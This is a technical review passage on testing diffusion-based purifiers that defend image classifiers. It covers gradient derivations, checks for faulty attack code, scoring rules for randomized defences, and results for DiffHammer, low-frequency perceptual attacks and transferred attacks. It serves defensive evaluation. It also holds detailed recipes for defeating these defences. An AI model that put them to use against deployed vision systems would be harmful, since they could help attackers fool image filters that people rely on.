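Kassis and colleagues explain these results with Theorem 3.1 in *DiffBreak*, which states that gradient attacks in effect target the diffusion model. This challenges the common view that diffusion purifiers project any input back onto the set of natural images.

The proof starts with the attacker's goal, the probability Q(x) of a wrong answer for input x. A path is the sequence of images from the noisy one down to the purified image x̂. Averaging over all paths gives

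Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · p(path | x) d(path)

The classifier's answer depends only on x̂, so for a given path it does not change when x changes. If the functions are smooth enough to swap the gradient and the integral, the gradient acts only on the probability of each path:

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂) · ∇ₓp(path | x) d(path)

On this reading, the attack works entirely by changing how likely the purifier is to produce each image. For example, suppose the purifier turns an input into a cat picture 90% of the time and a truck picture 10% of the time. The classifier gives a wrong answer with probability 0.02 for the cat picture and 0.97 for the truck picture, so Q = 0.115. If the attacker changes the input so that the purifier produces the truck picture 60% of the time, Q rises to 0.59, although the classifier's error probability for each picture stays the same.

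Nobody can compute ∇ₓp(path | x) directly in this setting. The last part of the proof rewrites the average over paths as an average over the random numbers that produce them:

∇Q(x) = −E[∇ₓP(y | x̂)]

Here y is the true label, and once the random numbers are fixed, x̂ is an ordinary function of x. An attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging gradients over several runs (EOT). The usual attack therefore already includes the gradient for shifting the purifier's output, so the attacker needs no special loss.

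The theorem adds little to the chain rule. It equates two standard ways of writing the gradient of an average, and the same steps work for any smooth purifier with randomness, such as one that blurs the image by a random amount. The attacker changes the score model's inputs, while its weights stay fixed. Kassis and colleagues write that the attack optimises the weights, but "weights that depend on x" is only a way of describing the effect of changing the inputs.

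The theorem also doesn't include a perturbation budget, so it gives the direction in which the output distribution moves but not how far an attacker can move it with changes of at most 8/255. A purifier could satisfy the theorem and still be robust if every permitted change had too small an effect. The attacks provide the evidence that DiffPure is not such a purifier. The theorem does show that an attacker can influence the purifier's output distribution, so the purifier is not a fixed filter that the attacker can only try to evade.

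### Signs of a weak attack

A tester can check for most of these faults before running an attack that takes days. The table lists warning signs and a check for each.

| Sign | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A cruder gradient works as well as the exact one | An error in the checkpointing code | Shorten the purifier until ordinary gradients fit in memory, fix the random numbers and compare the two gradients |
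| The gradients match on a short run, but the full attack is weak | Errors that build up with length, such as rounded times | On a full run, compare every recomputed image with the one from the forward pass |
| Repeated gradients for one image disagree | Too few EOT runs | Average more runs until the disagreement stops shrinking |
| The exact gradient equals the BPDA gradient | A sign function, rounding or a zero second derivative | Use a smooth replacement in the backward pass |
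| A guided purifier scores far above unguided ones | A missing path through the guidance | Nudge one pixel with the noise fixed, and compare the change in loss with the gradient's prediction |
| Accuracy falls as the surrogate takes more steps | A surrogate that is too coarse | Add steps until accuracy levels off, or use checkpointing |
| PGD beats AutoAttack by a wide margin | Randomness upsetting AutoAttack's automatic choices | Run both and report the lower score |
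| The loss is still rising when the attack stops | Too few attack steps | Continue until the loss levels off |
| Accuracy rises when the tester purifies the saved images again | Lucky draws counted as successes | Save the finished images and score them with fresh random numbers |

The most basic check compares checkpointed and ordinary gradients on a short run. In Du and colleagues' tests, the two agreed to within about one part in a million. But agreement on a few steps cannot rule out the time-rounding fault, because its error grows with the length of the run. In Kassis and colleagues' measurements, the error passed 90% of the gradient's norm only at about t* = 0.03, or 30 steps, which is more than Lee and Kim could fit into memory for an ordinary gradient. Comparing recomputed images with the originals works for a run of any length, because it needs only the images that checkpointing already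 stores. If every recomputed image matches exactly, the backward pass has rebuilt the same steps the purifier took. For a guided purifier, the tester must also confirm that the code computes gradients through the guidance paths, since the images can match even when those gradients are missing.

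## Scoring a purifier whose output is random

A diffusion purifier draws new noise on every run, so the system may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Even with exact gradients, an attack often produces images that fool the system only some of the time. Testers need a rule for when such an image counts as a failure. In one test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, two reasonable rules gave robust accuracies of 17% and 39%.

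### Three scoring rules

Suppose the system gets a finished adversarial image wrong with probability p on each run. The chance that the image counts as correct is:

- single scoring: 1 − p
- worst-of-N scoring: (1 − p)ᴺ
- majority-vote scoring, for odd N: Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (N − 1)/2

Here k is the number of wrong runs and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The score for a whole test is the average over its images.

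Single scoring applies when the system purifies each input once and the attacker gets one try. Worst-of-N scoring applies when the attacker can submit the same image N times and needs only one success, for instance at a login that locks after N failures. A spam filter usually sets no such limit, so the attacker can keep trying, and any p above zero is enough to succeed eventually. Majority-vote scoring applies when the defender purifies each input N times and returns the most common answer.

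With 11 runs, the rules give very different results for the same image:

| Chance that one run fails | One run is right | All 11 runs are right | A majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 2% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.004% | 25% |

Voting helps the defender when p, the chance that the attack succeeds on a single run, is below one half, and hurts when p is above it. To beat a voting defender, an attacker has to make most runs fail. An attacker who can resubmit needs only one run to fail, and even if p is 0.01, 230 submissions give a 90% chance of that.

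The majority formula assumes that all the wrong runs agree on one wrong class. If they are spread over several classes, the correct label can win with less than half the votes, so the formula gives a lower limit.

### Why one run per image is not enough

Two purifiers can have the same single-run score and very different resubmission risks. Suppose both score 50%. One always fails on half the images and never fails on the other half, so its worst-of-10 score is also 50%. The other fails half the time on every image, so its worst-of-10 score is 0.1%.

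In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that single-run tests understate the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. They prove that a tester needs at least M runs per image for an unbiased estimate of robustness against M submissions. After one run, the tester has to assume that an image that survived would survive every time. In their test of DiffPure, 46.3% of images failed on some runs but not on others, and single-run scoring overstated robustness against ten submissions by 17.9 points.

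Worst-of-N scoring also penalises a defence for mistakes it makes without an attack. DiffPure classified unattacked images correctly in 91.0% of runs, but it classified only 76.6% of the images correctly in all ten runs. A worst-of-10 score under attack should therefore be compared with 76.6%, not with the usual clean accuracy.

### How averaged gradients can conflict

EOT averages the gradients from several runs. This assumes that one change to the image can fool the classifier on most runs. Wang and colleagues argue that different runs of a diffusion purifier often need different changes, a problem they call the gradient dilemma.

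An attack that maximises the average loss can miss a change that would fool the classifier in most runs. Suppose an attacker can shift an image by a single number r. The loss is 10 − (r − 6)² in 60% of runs and 10 − (r + 6)² in the other 40%, and the classifier is wrong when the loss is above zero. A shift of 6 would fool the classifier in 60% of runs. But the average loss is highest at r = 1.2, where the two losses are about −13 and −42, so an attack that maximises the average never fools the classifier.

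The *DiffHammer* paper proves more generally that attacking the average works less well than attacking one group of runs when the loss in each group has a single rounded peak and the peaks are far enough apart. Real loss surfaces have many peaks, so the theorem shows that the conflict can happen but not how often it does.

### How DiffHammer selects runs

DiffHammer looks for the largest group of runs that one change can fool, and concentrates on that group. Each step works as follows:

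1. Purify the current image ten times. For each run, record the loss and the classifier's gradient at the purified image. This gradient takes little computation because it doesn't go back through the purifier.
2. Search for one shift of the purified images that would fool as many runs as possible. Predict each run's new loss from its current loss and gradient.
3. Give each run a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its predicted loss, so that runs the shared shift cannot fool count for little.
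4. Average the classifier's gradients using these weights.
5. Send the average back through the purifier for one representative run, blend it with the previous step's gradient and take an ordinary attack step.

Computing the attack's gradients with ten backward passes through the purifier instead of one lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by a further 3.5 points, but took about ten times as long. Leaving the purifier out of the gradient weakened the attack, and accuracy rose by 27 points.

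Wang and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and up to 150 steps. The classifier was a WideResNet-70-16. The average columns give the share of ten runs per image that were correct, which estimates the single-run score. GDMP is the guided purifier that steers towards its input.

| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst-of-10 | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
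| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% | 52.83% | 37.70% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

DiffHammer was also faster. On DiffPure, it came close to its best average result in 20 steps, a level PGD did not reach in 150. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 31.25% at 4/255, while PGD lowered it to 46.88%.

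For smaller perturbations, the scoring rule mattered more than the choice of attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's average accuracy was 78.38% under PGD and 74.49% under DiffHammer, but its worst-of-10 accuracy was 44.53% and 41.41%, respectively. A purifier can also make an adversarially trained classifier more vulnerable to resubmission. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own, but with DiffPure in front, it averaged 53.5% under BPDA and scored 35.2% on worst-of-10.

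### DiffBreak's results over repeated runs

As explained earlier, DiffHammer's code mismatched the purifier's forward and backward steps. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with exact gradients, using the same type of classifier, 256 CIFAR-10 images, up to 100 attack steps and ten runs per step. "Standard" is AutoAttack's version of PGD with the ordinary averaged gradient.

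| Attack, exact gradients | DiffPure, worst-of-10 | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst-of-10 | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The standard attack's worst-of-10 figures are about 14 points lower for DiffPure and 30 points lower for GDMP than those for PGD in *DiffHammer*. (*DiffBreak* lists the two older figures the wrong way round.)

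On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 and scored each image on eight runs:

| Purifier and classifier | Worst-of-8 | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 20.70% | 32.83% |

These worst-of-N tests are harsher than the formula suggests. Kassis and colleagues score ten runs at every attack step and stop at the first failure, so an image may have to survive 1,000 runs. An image that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of surviving ten runs but a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The test is therefore a better model of an attacker who can submit a long series of slightly different images than of one who gets ten tries with a finished image.

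The paper's 20-run test comes closer to the formula because it scores only the final image, after 20 attack steps. DiffPure scored 35.16% with the same type of classifier, about twice its worst-of-10 score, although the shorter attack probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues, who introduced this protocol, reported 56.25% for DiffPure with a smaller classifier, but Kassis and colleagues got 30.86% with that classifier.

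Stopping early can also distort majority votes. An image whose majority vote is wrong 8% of the time would almost certainly be misclassified at least once in 100 attack steps. Votes over more runs are steadier. When the number of runs increased from ten to 128, majority-vote accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.8% to 32.81% for GDMP, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over 128 runs instead of ten. On an A100 processor, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one run, 6.5 seconds for ten in parallel and 26.5 seconds for 128.

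DiffPure's worst-of-128 score was 17.58%, no lower than its worst-of-10 score. So 45 of the 256 images were classified correctly in all 128 runs at every step. For those images, the protection doesn't depend on lucky random draws, at least under this attack.

### Do special attacks help?

Kassis and colleagues conclude that neither DiffHammer nor DiffAttack improves on a standard attack with correct gradients. They argue that an attacker with accurate gradients can already steer the purifier's random paths, so runs are not fixed as vulnerable or invulnerable. In their view, DiffHammer looked better in its original test because faulty gradients had weakened the other attacks.

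Their theoretical argument doesn't remove the conflict that Wang and colleagues describe. In the one-dimensional example, the averaged attack fails even though the gradients are exact. DiffHammer also recalculates its weights at every step, so it doesn't need a fixed division. Experiments are needed to show whether such conflicts matter in practice.

Experiments give mixed results on whether selecting runs helps an attack. Against GDMP under majority voting, DiffHammer left 65 of 256 images correctly classified and the standard attack left 43. Kassis and colleagues treat this as evidence against selecting runs. But against DiffPure under worst-of-10 scoring, DiffHammer left 26 images and the standard attack left 44, a gap they attribute to random variation. If the samples were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of either size about once in 50 tests. Because the same table contains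 several comparisons, neither gap settles the question.

The scoring rule may explain part of the pattern. DiffHammer concentrates on runs that share a weakness, which can be enough when the attacker needs only one run to fail. If those runs are fewer than half, the majority vote is still correct. But this doesn't explain why DiffHammer had no advantage against GDMP under worst-of-10 scoring.

The evidence against DiffAttack's extra loss is clearer. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, DiffPure's majority accuracy was 42.21% under DiffAttack and 32.81% under the standard attack, so the standard attack was stronger. DiffAttack did slightly better against GDMP on CIFAR-10, by six or eight images.

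### When lucky failures overstate an attack

Stopping an attack the first time the defense fails can make the attack look stronger than it is, as the retest of DiffAttack showed. The resulting figure is neither a single-run score nor a fair worst-of-N score for a stated number of submissions.

In that retest, Du and colleagues measured 55.49% accuracy for DiffPure on one run, compared with the reported 46.88%. Averaging the classifier's scores over 50 runs raised accuracy to 61.57%. For a purifier based on another diffusion model, accuracy rose from the reported 54.69% to 67.65%. The original and repeated tests used different images, so not all of the increase comes from rescoring.

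Averaging over more runs can lower measured accuracy as well as raise it. Under Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 45.69% on one run and 42.75% over 50. Under their weaker ℓ2 attack, averaging raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%. Averaging favours the usual outcome for each image, so it removes occasional correct classifications as well as occasional errors.

In one example that Du and colleagues plotted, the loss was much lower at the first failure than later in the attack, and it levelled off after about 20 steps. An attack that stops at the first failure may save an image that later steps could have made more reliable. Du and colleagues recommend saving either the final image or the one with the highest loss, then scoring it separately. Scoring is also much faster than attacking. For the energy-based purifier, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with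 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

### Sampling error

Purifier tests use few images because each attack takes so much computation. If a sample of n images gives an accuracy of a, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / n)

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 256 images and 45% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the interval is about 6 points either way, from 39% to 51%. It would be nearly 10 points either way with 100 images and 1 point with 10,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

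Running the purifier more often reduces the noise from its random draws but not the noise from the choice of images. In three trials by Du and colleagues on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, single-run accuracy under attack was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging over 50 runs narrowed the range to 55.00–58.33%, but with only 60 images the confidence interval still extends more than 12 points either way.

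Two attacks are easier to compare on the same images, because only the images where their results differ matter. Suppose 11 more images out of 256 survive one attack than the other, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. If the results differ on 29 images, split 20 to 9, the gap is about two standard errors. If they differ on 109, split 60 to 49, it is about one. Kassis and colleagues found a gap of this size between approximate and exact gradients in a majority-vote test and called it unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. The two totals, 43.75% and 39.45%, are not enough to support that conclusion because they don't show how many images had different results.

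### How much protection comes from hidden noise

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use. Liu and Wei report that accuracy fell to 16.8%.

In Liu and Wei's version of this test, the gap between hidden noise (59.3%) and known noise (23.7%) was 35.6 points. Clean accuracy was nearly the same with fresh noise (86.0%) and fixed noise (85.8%).

The 35.6 points probably overstate how much hiding the noise helps. Liu and Wei used few EOT samples, and stronger attacks have reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 45%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.0% with hidden noise to 29.5% with known noise, but those attacks used only BPDA because exact gradients took too much computation, so true accuracy is probably lower in both cases.

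To see why hidden noise hinders an attacker, Liu and Wei built adversarial images for one fixed set of random numbers and tested them with another. Accuracy was 77.4%, about eight points below clean accuracy. The changes made for different sets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average correlation of 0.08. The changes made by an EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with those made by an attack that knew the noise, so EOT finds a somewhat better direction, but still far from the best one for the run being scored.

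The purifier's own noise also affects its output much more than a small change to the input does. In Liu and Wei's measurements, the variance due to noise was about 170 times the variance due to the input. Known-noise accuracy is the right score only for a system that reuses the same noise for every input or whose random numbers an attacker can predict.

### How compression protects some images

The accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise must come from something else. Liu and Wei attribute it to compression, the shrinking of small differences between inputs that the account of DiffPure's diffusion time described. They measure it as

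compression rate = ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

where f is the purifier with its noise fixed, x₀ is a clean image and x is a slightly changed copy. A rate of 0.2 means that the purifier reduces a change to a fifth of its length.

One experiment compared three ways of running a diffusion model with t* = 0.1. One of them, "reverse only", skips the initial noising and only denoises. Another, DDIM, adds noise at the start but denoises deterministically.

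| Method | Compression rate for random changes | Accuracy with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noising and random denoising | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| Reverse only | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.9% |

Stronger compression again went with higher accuracy. If Liu and Wei's explanation is right, a rate of 0.23 effectively shrinks a budget of 8/255 to about 1.8/255 before the image reaches the classifier. The bare classifier's accuracy under smaller attacks followed a similar but not identical curve.

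That explanation is incomplete, because adversarial changes shrink much less than random ones. With noising and random denoising, PGD's changes kept 80% of their length on images that withstood the attack and 99% on images that did not. Liu and Wei also found that the purifier shrank changes in more than 90% of directions to less than a quarter of their length, but enlarged changes in 1.3% of directions. For a CIFAR-10 photo, that 1.3% is about 40 directions out of 3,072, and an attacker with exact gradients can look for them. Compression probably protects images mainly by leaving attackers fewer useful directions.

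Their theoretical analysis supports the same conclusion. It finds that diffusion models compress changes that move an image away from natural images, but largely preserve changes from one natural image to another. A purifier needs to preserve some of these differences so that the classifier can tell a cat from a dog.

The reverse-only version did best when the noise was known. Increasing t* from 0.1 to 0.2 raised its accuracy from 34.9% to 46.5%, and this gain did not rely on secret random numbers. At t* = 0.3, accuracy fell to 42.6%. Liu and Wei warn that gradients may become unreliable over such long runs, so even 42.6% may be too high.

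## Testing with smoother changes and transferred attacks

Most of the scores so far assume an attacker who has the purifier's weights and changes each colour value by at most a few levels. Attackers who instead limit how visible the overall change is can reduce DiffPure's accuracy to almost zero, even when the defender takes a majority vote. Hiding the purifier also gives less protection than expected, at least when the attacker knows the classifier.

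### Why the pixel budget is a convention

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls small bounded changes "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning". They are convenient to study, as fruit flies are in genetics. Researchers choose ε small enough that every altered image keeps the original's true label. But the paper stresses that this set-up is a tool for basic research and does not model real attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points to a lack of concrete security scenarios that require such a limit. For instance, an attacker who controls part of a screen that an AI agent reads can create an image from scratch instead of altering someone else's. *Position* (2025) still described robustness to small changes as a "toy" problem on which progress had been slow.

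Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. If a CIFAR-10-sized picture has a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 colour values from one end of the scale to the other, but few people would see the difference. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the usual budget, and the ℓ2 distance is 9.8, about 20 times the usual budget. Blurring, by contrast, can change an image's appearance a lot while the ℓ2 distance stays small.

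### Measuring perceptual distance

The usual replacement is a limit on LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run both images through an image network such as VGG or AlexNet, and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
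3. Multiply the difference between the two lists by a learned weight for each channel, and take the squared length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

where ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the scaled activations of the two images at one position in layer l, wₗ holds the weights, and the inner sum runs over the layer's Hₗ × Wₗ positions. Identical images have distance zero.

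The weights come from 484,000 human judgements. In most, a person saw a small patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Even without fitted weights, three standard networks agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63.2% for ℓ2 distance. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so no measure could have scored much higher.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether LPIPS also matches human judgments of adversarial images. They showed people an original and an altered photo for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of "different" answers correlated with LPIPS distance at 0.94. Two of the attacks used LPIPS as their limit, so they could have exploited errors in the neural network that computes it. But a high correlation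 across types of attack doesn't guarantee that every image below a given LPIPS limit looks unchanged.

LPIPS limits also depend on the network and the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, left out the weights and took a square root, so their CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 can't be compared with the limit of 0.05 in the tests below, which used VGG.

### The low-frequency attack

PGD sets each colour value separately, so neighbouring pixels often change in different directions. Kassis and colleagues argue that a diffusion purifier's noise easily hides such changes, and that smooth, low-frequency changes survive it better.

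DiffPure's noise hides smooth changes less well than fine ones because it partly averages out across neighbouring pixels. At t* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels. If an attack brightens an 8 by 8 block of pixels by 8 levels, the block's average rises by nearly 8, while the noise typically moves it by only 41/√64, or about 5. If the attack instead brightens and darkens alternate pixels, the average stays the same and the attack shows up only in differences between neighbours, where the noise is much larger. The purifier is also more likely to keep a brighter block, because real photos contain gentle shading but few fine checkerboards.

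The attack is an adaptation of UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks from images. It uses filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere and would soon damage the picture. Here every pixel has its own weights, which the attack learns, and neighbours of a very different colour count for less, which preserves edges. For CIFAR-10, the attack applies four filters in a row, with neighbourhoods from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels. It works as follows:

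1. Start with the original image x, a direct change δ of zero, and filters that leave every pixel as it is.
2. Add δ to the image and pass the result through the filters F to get x′ = F(x + δ). The filters spread each direct change over its neighbours.
3. Purify several copies of x′ and classify them.
4. Stop if the majority vote is wrong and the LPIPS distance from x to x′ is at most 0.05.
5. Otherwise, adjust δ and the filter weights using exact gradients, and return to step 2.

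The adjustments aim to minimise

L(x′) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0)

where L is the amount by which the true class's score exceeds that of its best rival after purification. The second term is zero within the limit and rises steeply beyond it. On ImageNet c is 10,000, so exceeding the limit by 0.001 adds 10 to the total.

Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images per dataset, with a majority vote over 128 purified copies for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

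| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 72.54% | 0.00% | 73.05% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 0.00% | 71.88% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 0.00% | 75.00% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19% | 2.73% | 93.36% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 3.13% | 92.19% | 0.39% |

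The highest figure, 3.13%, is eight images. The same system kept 47.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

The evidence that people can't see these changes is weaker. Kassis and colleagues write that the 0.05 limit guarantees imperceptibility, but they took it from earlier work and didn't run their own study with viewers. The example images they publish are the only direct evidence for these particular attacks. The limit is especially uncertain for CIFAR-10, because LPIPS is based on people's judgements of 64 by 64 pixel patches, which have four times the area of a CIFAR-10 photo.

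### Attacks outside the tested budget

A defender can object that they never claimed to protect against this attack. Kassis and colleagues concede that it is "not norm-bounded", meaning that it has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. If a purifier was designed and tested for changes of up to 8/255, a larger change that defeats it doesn't show that it fails within that limit.

But the DiffPure paper also presents the method as a defence against unseen attacks, citing its 55.0% accuracy under StAdv. StAdv isn't limited by a pixel budget either, because it moves pixels. If a colour value of 40 lies next to one of 200, sampling halfway between them gives 120, a change of 80 levels. The objection therefore applies to DiffPure's score at 8/255 but not to the claim that it handles unseen attacks.

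With exact gradients, StAdv also defeated every system that Kassis and colleagues tried, on both datasets and under majority vote. They give example images but no accuracies, so this result can't replace the 55.0%, though it suggests that figure was far too high. On ImageNet, the attack had to move pixels so far that it visibly damaged the photos, and it stopped finding adversarial examples when the testers restricted it to preserve quality. CIFAR-10 photos already look blurry, which hides the distortion. StAdv is a useful test of purifiers for small images, but a success on large ones means little unless someone has checked the images for visible damage.

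Adversarially trained classifiers are also vulnerable, so these results don't favor adversarial training. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the low-frequency attack reduced accuracy to 0.78%. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers against changes with a small LPIPS distance, but their strongest perceptual attack still reduced the best one to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

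### Attackers who cannot see the purifier

A company might keep its purifier private to try to stop white-box attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tests what an attacker can do with a different, public purifier. The attacker has full access to the public purifier but can't access or query the private one.

PGDTransfer is a deliberately simple attack that takes 40 PGD steps of 1/255 through a diffusion purifier with three deterministic DDIM steps, averaging gradients over five runs. It keeps the image with the highest loss and submits it unchanged to eight other purifiers. Three are simple (an averaging filter, added noise followed by a filter, and JPEG compression), and the other five use diffusion. The table gives the share of 500 ImageNet-style photos that each system got wrong.

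| Target purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone, 4/255 | PGDTransfer, 4/255 | PGDTransfer, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.6% |
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Noise and filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 99.6% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 97.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 97.4% |
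| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| Divide and Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 98.2% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255, including the classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers.

Attacks seem to work almost as well without access to the purifier. With full access and the same budget, Du and colleagues fooled DiffPure and a ResNet-50 on about two thirds of the photos that the system had classified correctly. PGDTransfer, which had no access to the purifier, fooled DiffPure on 63.6%, though on different photos.

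Some of the low-frequency attack's success may come from its looser LPIPS limit rather than its smoothness. Wang and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance of 0.0258 for PGDTransfer's images at 4/255, about half of what Kassis and colleagues allowed the low-frequency attack, if both teams used the same version of LPIPS. When Wang and colleagues limited their version of the low-frequency attack to 0.0258, it transferred less well than PGDTransfer, with an average of 58.1%. But their description mentions the perceptual limit but no filters, so they may not have tested smoothing. A fair comparison would give smoothed and unsmoothed attacks the same LPIPS limit.

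### How well the controls work

Tests of transferred attacks often allow changes of 16/255, which can damage an image so much that many models fail from the damage alone. Wang and colleagues therefore used 4/255 for their main test. They also ran a targeted version at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to push an image into one particular class. The targeted attack produced the chosen class 66.0% of the time against DiffPure, which is strong evidence that the two purifiers share a weakness.

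The test was also meant to include only images that every system classified correctly before the attack, but the "no attack" column shows some errors. Randomness might explain a few errors by the diffusion purifiers, but JPEG compression and the averaging filter give the same output every time and should have made none. The test may have included all images that the classifier gets right without a purifier. If so, the success rates include some errors that the attack did not cause, but for the diffusion purifiers these are far too few to change the conclusion.

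The third control was to put the same ResNet-50 behind every purifier, so that only the purifier varied. The attacker therefore knew the classifier exactly. This is realistic if a company downloads a public classifier and adds a private purifier, but not if it keeps both private.

Wang and colleagues argue that sharing a classifier does not by itself make attacks transfer. When they built the attack through the averaging filter instead of the DDIM purifier, it fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. This shows that the choice of stand-in purifier matters, but it doesn't show how much of the 63.6% would remain with another classifier. Their tests without purifiers suggest that the loss could be large. At 4/255, PGD examples built on a ResNet-50 fooled three classifiers of other designs 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of seven attack methods reached 14.3%. Examples built through a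 purifier might transfer better than these, so measuring the loss would take a separate experiment.

### Sensitivity maps

To explain why attacks transfer, Wang and colleagues map which parts of a purified image still respond to small changes in the input. A sensitivity map needs no gradients, so it works for JPEG compression as well as for diffusion:

1. Purify an image ten times and average the outputs.
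2. Raise or lower every input value by 16/255 at random, then purify and average again. Repeat this for five random patterns.
3. Label an output value 0 if none of the patterns moves it by more than 2/255.
4. Label it −1 if every pattern moves it by more than that and always in the same direction, even though the input value went both up and down.
5. Label everything else +1, for "sensitive".

For example, if a value rises by about 5 levels whether the input went up or down, the purifier is smoothing it, and an attacker has little control over it. If the value rises and falls with the input, the attacker can use it.

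The similarity of two purifiers is the cosine similarity of their maps, averaged over 100 images, and it was positive for every pair. The maps also suggest why the averaging filter was a poor stand-in for DiffPure. The filter leaves many values sensitive, so an attack built through it can rely on values that a stronger purifier smooths away.

Positive similarity is weaker evidence of shared weak spots than the transfer rates are, because it also rises when two purifiers smooth the same values. If two purifiers each smoothed 90% of values and left 10% sensitive, in unrelated places, their maps would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.64. A better test would compare each pair with the similarity expected by chance, or count only the overlap of sensitive values.

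### Which attacks to run for which claim

A claim that covers several kinds of attack needs a union score, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Accuracy on a single attack can be high even when few images survive them all. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the DiffPure comparison, which came from Laidlaw and colleagues, kept 54.5% accuracy under an attack that shifts colours, but its union score over that attack and the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks was 1.0%.

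It makes sense to run a transferred attack first because it is faster. PGDTransfer takes 2.3 minutes per image, while a white-box attack with exact gradients and eight purified copies took Kassis and colleagues about 75 seconds per step on an ImageNet photo, or about two hours for 100 steps. If the transferred attack does better than the white-box one, the white-box attack has a fault. For CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues recommend ten purified copies for routine use and 64 to 128 for testing a new attack.

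| Claim about the purifier | Attacks to run | How to score them |
|---|---|---|
| It withstands changes of up to ε | PGD with EOT and exact gradients, and AutoAttack, both at that ε | On one run or by majority vote, whichever the deployed system uses |
| It withstands repeated submissions | The same attacks | Worst-of-N, where N is the number of tries the service allows |
| It withstands unfamiliar attacks | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv, colour-shifting and low-frequency attacks | Union score |
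| It withstands changes people can't see | Smoothed and unsmoothed attacks with the same LPIPS limit | Accuracy at several limits, with people checking the images |
| It is safe because it is secret | PGDTransfer through a public diffusion purifier, first with the deployed classifier and then with a different one | Share of images fooled, out of those the target classified correctly before the attack |
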